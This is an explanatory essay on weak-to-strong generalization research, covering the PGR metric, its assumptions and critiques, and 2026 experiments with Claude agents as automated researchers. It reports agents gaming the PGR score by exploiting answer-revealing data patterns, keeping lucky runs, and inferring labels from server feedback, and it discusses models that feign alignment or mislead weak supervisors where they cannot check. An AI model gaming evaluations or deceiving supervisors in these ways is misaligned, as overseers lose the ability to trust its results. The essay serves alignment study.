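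Researchers still use PGR as a target. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Claude agents raised PGR to 0.97 on a chat preference task with small models, where two human researchers had reached 0.23. But one of the agents' best methods brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

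## Do results with weak and strong models carry over to people and superhuman systems?

Researchers can compute PGR only on tasks with known answers, but the superalignment team wanted it to guide work on tasks that nobody can check. In an appendix on method, Burns and colleagues proposed that a setup is analogous to the future problem if its results don't rely on assumptions that will no longer hold. By this standard, researchers should list their assumptions and test how much the results change without them.

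They also suggested checking whether developers could eventually use weak-to-strong methods to teach GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only from a GPT-3-level model. If the methods never become useful on current models, something is probably wrong. But usefulness today would not be enough, and they thought alignment research often prioritized it over finding methods that would keep working.

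Burns and colleagues stressed two differences between their experiment and the future problem that could make the 2023 results look too good. Future models may find human errors easy to imitate, and the models they tested had already seen human-level answers in pretraining.

### Errors that are easy to copy

A superhuman model that has learned from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. If people train it on their own labels, it may learn to predict those labels, mistakes included, instead of giving its best answer. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. They still copied some errors, since they often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones.

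To test how much this mattered, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding them to the questions. Each question included either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect". Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although that loss still helped on several tasks.

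This is an extreme test, because people won't include their own answer with every question they give a superhuman model. The model would have to predict those answers, and it would predict some human mistakes better than others. The real effect probably lies between the two sets of results, but the experiment can't show where.

The kind of errors a weak supervisor makes matters as well as the number. In a simplified experiment, the researchers trained basic classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The weak classifiers used only part of the representation and the student used all of it, so the student could copy its supervisor exactly, including its errors, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the researchers trained the student on labels that were equally accurate but had random errors, it did much better.

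How far a student can outperform its supervisor depends partly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of a supervisor's labels are correct. If the mistakes are random, most labels in any large group of similar questions are still right, and a student that learns the overall pattern can score close to 100%. Now suppose the supervisor gets every short question right and every long one wrong, and 30% of the questions are long. A student can learn exactly that rule and score 70%, no better than the supervisor, for a PGR of 0, and more labels of this kind would only make it copy the supervisor more closely.

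The researchers also tried different error patterns on the language tasks. They flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest ones, or those hardest for the strong ceiling model, while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. The students' results varied widely, so knowing how often people are right is not enough to predict how well a model will learn from them.

Later theory supports this. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the best supervisor depends on the student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that research on the subject generally assumes clean data, but real supervisors and data often have systematic biases. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check: having third graders supervise the strongest models and seeing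 whether the results looked similar.

### Answers the models had already seen

The GPT-4 models were pretrained on a lot of text by people who could do the language tasks, and very probably on science questions like those in the tests. The students may therefore have learned the necessary abilities from human examples. No such examples exist for superhuman abilities. A model might develop those through reinforcement learning instead, and they could be harder to bring out.

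The image experiment partly addresses this worry, because its students had seen no labels in pretraining. But people are good at recognizing objects, so the experiment provides little evidence about superhuman abilities. Leakage may also have helped generative fine-tuning, the method that worked best on the ChatGPT preference data. Some of the responses the student learned to predict may have come from people or stronger models.

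### What the plan takes for granted

In another appendix, Burns and colleagues listed further assumptions behind using weak-to-strong generalization for alignment. They thought these might be false, and wanted researchers to test them or prepare in case they were.

The most important assumption is that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so won't pretend to be aligned. People could then draw out the abilities of a capable but safe model. If the assumption is false, a model might answer questions well when people can check the answers and mislead them on the rest. Its PGR would still be high, because researchers compute PGR on questions they can check.

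Several other assumptions could also fail:

- The model has a concept such as honesty that extends to new cases in the way people would want if they understood everything the model does.
- That concept holds up when developers optimize for it, or doesn't need to. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models but did not use them to train another model. A reward model that is right about 90% of ordinary answers could still fail if the other model learned to produce the kind it misjudges.
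- Moderately superhuman models are enough to solve alignment, and people have them for long enough before much more capable ones arrive.
- People can align a superhuman researcher without first settling hard questions about human values.

Critics of the last assumption replied that the superhuman researcher would probably have to answer those questions itself, and people might not know whether it had succeeded. One response is that people could give the researcher only uncontroversial problems, such as extending human life, which makes the plan easier to defend but less ambitious.

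### Is a small model a fair substitute for people?

Ansh objected that a GPT-2-level supervisor is far too weak to use the oversight tools that people would have. A person can ask a model to criticize its own answer, or split a task into parts and delegate them, so in this respect the experiment may underestimate what people could achieve. Ansh accepted that researchers would have to study the two approaches somewhat separately for a while, because even the best models at the time were barely good enough for such tools.

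In 2026, Wen and colleagues included a method in which the strong model learns to write critiques for its weak supervisor. But the supervisor had only half a billion parameters, so it was a poor substitute for a person reading a critique.

Another objection is that the experiment tests how to get a capability out of a model, such as finding better chess moves, which is different from making the model do what people want. Burns and colleagues argued that some of the capabilities people need are relevant to alignment. For example, a superhuman model may know whether code contains a backdoor, and people could use that knowledge to judge other models.

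The researcher Abram Demski (2025) argued in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* that the problem is relevant to alignment wherever people lack accurate feedback, as they clearly do for human values, but that solving it would not necessarily solve alignment.

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* criticizes earlier work for relying on yes-or-no classification instead of practical alignment tasks. It also finds the effect in the three areas in its title. The effect is therefore less likely to be limited to the original tests, but these results don't show what happens on tasks that people can't judge.

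Some critics also questioned the need for labels. People may know what they want from a superhuman system, such as not hurting anyone, but be unable to tell which of two incomprehensible actions would achieve it. Their labels would then be close to random, and they might do better to state the goal in words. That seems sensible, but they would still have to trust the model to follow instructions as faithfully on tasks they can't check as on tasks they can.

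### Would the effect survive a larger gap?

Demski compared weak-to-strong generalization to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they learn a mostly corrected version of the text. A strong enough student with enough data could learn the typos too. Demski therefore expected the effect to eventually disappear as the gap between the models grew.

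Burns and colleagues likewise expected ordinary training on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. On their language tasks, stopping training when the student was most accurate raised PGR by 15 percentage points, which suggests that students were picking up the supervisor's errors late in training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a simple case in linear regression where the student can't reproduce its teacher exactly because it has too few examples.

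In the 2023 experiment, larger students copied fewer errors, which is evidence against Demski's prediction, at least for that range of models. But Demski also pointed out that copying would be easier if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text from its supervisor. That could be a bigger problem now than in 2023, since more of the text online now comes from AI.

Demski also argued that if weak labels work by pointing the student model to good behavior in its pretraining data, the student should end up roughly as good as the best of that data, which in many fields means as good as the best people. Doing better would depend on tendencies of neural networks that don't come from human examples. Demski thought this might happen to some extent, but the case for expecting it was weaker.

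Demski proposed limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that each additional label counts for less. This could prevent the student from gradually becoming a copy of its weak supervisor, but Demski saw no reason to think it would help with superhuman performance. One of the original authors told Demski that they hadn't been working on the method because it sometimes failed.

### Mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

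EleutherAI concluded from its replication that even if a model generalizes as intended, people need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify that it does.

Ansh suggested using difficult subjects in which people can already judge the results. For example, designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, but people have made more progress on it. Researchers could train and test models on such subjects and hope that good behavior carries over to a different subject, rather than to harder questions. Ansh acknowledged that a scheming model could probably tell the subjects apart and behave well only where people could check.

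There is some evidence that models go wrong where their supervisors know least. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used weak models to train stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, then added a conflicting goal. One version of the training directly rewarded the stronger model for harmful predictions, and another also trained it on examples of helpful answers.

They looked at the questions that the student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fall on questions the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't. For example, if the conflict caused 100 new mistakes and 40 were on such questions, the score would be 0.4. In the tests with reward models, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. The scores rose as the gap between the models grew.

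A stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so some increase in the score is expected. But in the case Yang and colleagues examined, the score grew faster than the share of such questions, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive weaker ones. "Deceive" seems too strong, because the same pattern could appear without any intent. Where the supervisor is unsure or wrong, its labels do little to counter the conflicting goal. The practical problem remains, because these are the mistakes a supervisor is least likely to notice.

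Training only on labels that were confident and correct did not solve the problem, but adding a model of intermediate strength between supervisor and student helped somewhat. The researchers saw a similar pattern without a conflicting goal, but they couldn't rule out that the students in that case had simply learned from wrong labels.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a strong model's mistakes that it made confidently while the weak model was unsure. Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, this share ranged from 0.2% to 46%, though the second-highest was 16%. Two combinations on the same dataset had nearly equal upper bounds on their overall error (0.174 and 0.170), but shares of 16% and 7%. This kind of difference may not show up in an overall score such as accuracy or PGR. Osooli and colleagues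 called their results exploratory because they had only eight cases and used one family of models.

### AI agents and the PGR score

Anthropic's April 2026 study tested PGR as well as automated research, because it gave AI agents the score as a target. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each received a different, deliberately vague direction to explore and could share findings with the others. The agents didn't receive the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

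The two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on math and code. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on math but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the predictions the strong model made before any training, and these were much less accurate on code.

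Wen and colleagues also tested a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and relies more on the strong model's own prediction when a label looks doubtful. The gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The researchers' explanation was that the larger model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspected they had failed to bring out what the model knew because they had asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first. They also noted that the agents' methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and data. The first explanation is plausible but untested. Even if it is right, a high PGR on small models did not show whether the method would work on a larger one.

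The agents also gamed the score. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, which let them bypass the weak supervisor. Others kept whichever training run happened to score best, or worked out correct answers from the scores the server returned. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Some shortcuts also worked on test questions from different sources, which are commonly used to catch such problems.

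Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that cheated. The 0.97 may still be somewhat too high, because the agents could keep adjusting their methods to the test. The 0.94 on math is better evidence, because the agents had developed the method on chat data. However, the researchers allowed some tuning for the new task.

Wen and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Researchers need evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without merely fitting their methods to the test. Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because success had a single objective measure. For the follow-up study in August, it again chose problems on which it could measure progress, and contrasted them with "hard-to-supervise" tasks such as scalable oversight.

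Anthropic hoped that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. But researchers would need to agree on the correct answers to measure that progress with PGR, and the experts in the TASTE study often disagreed about which proposals were better.
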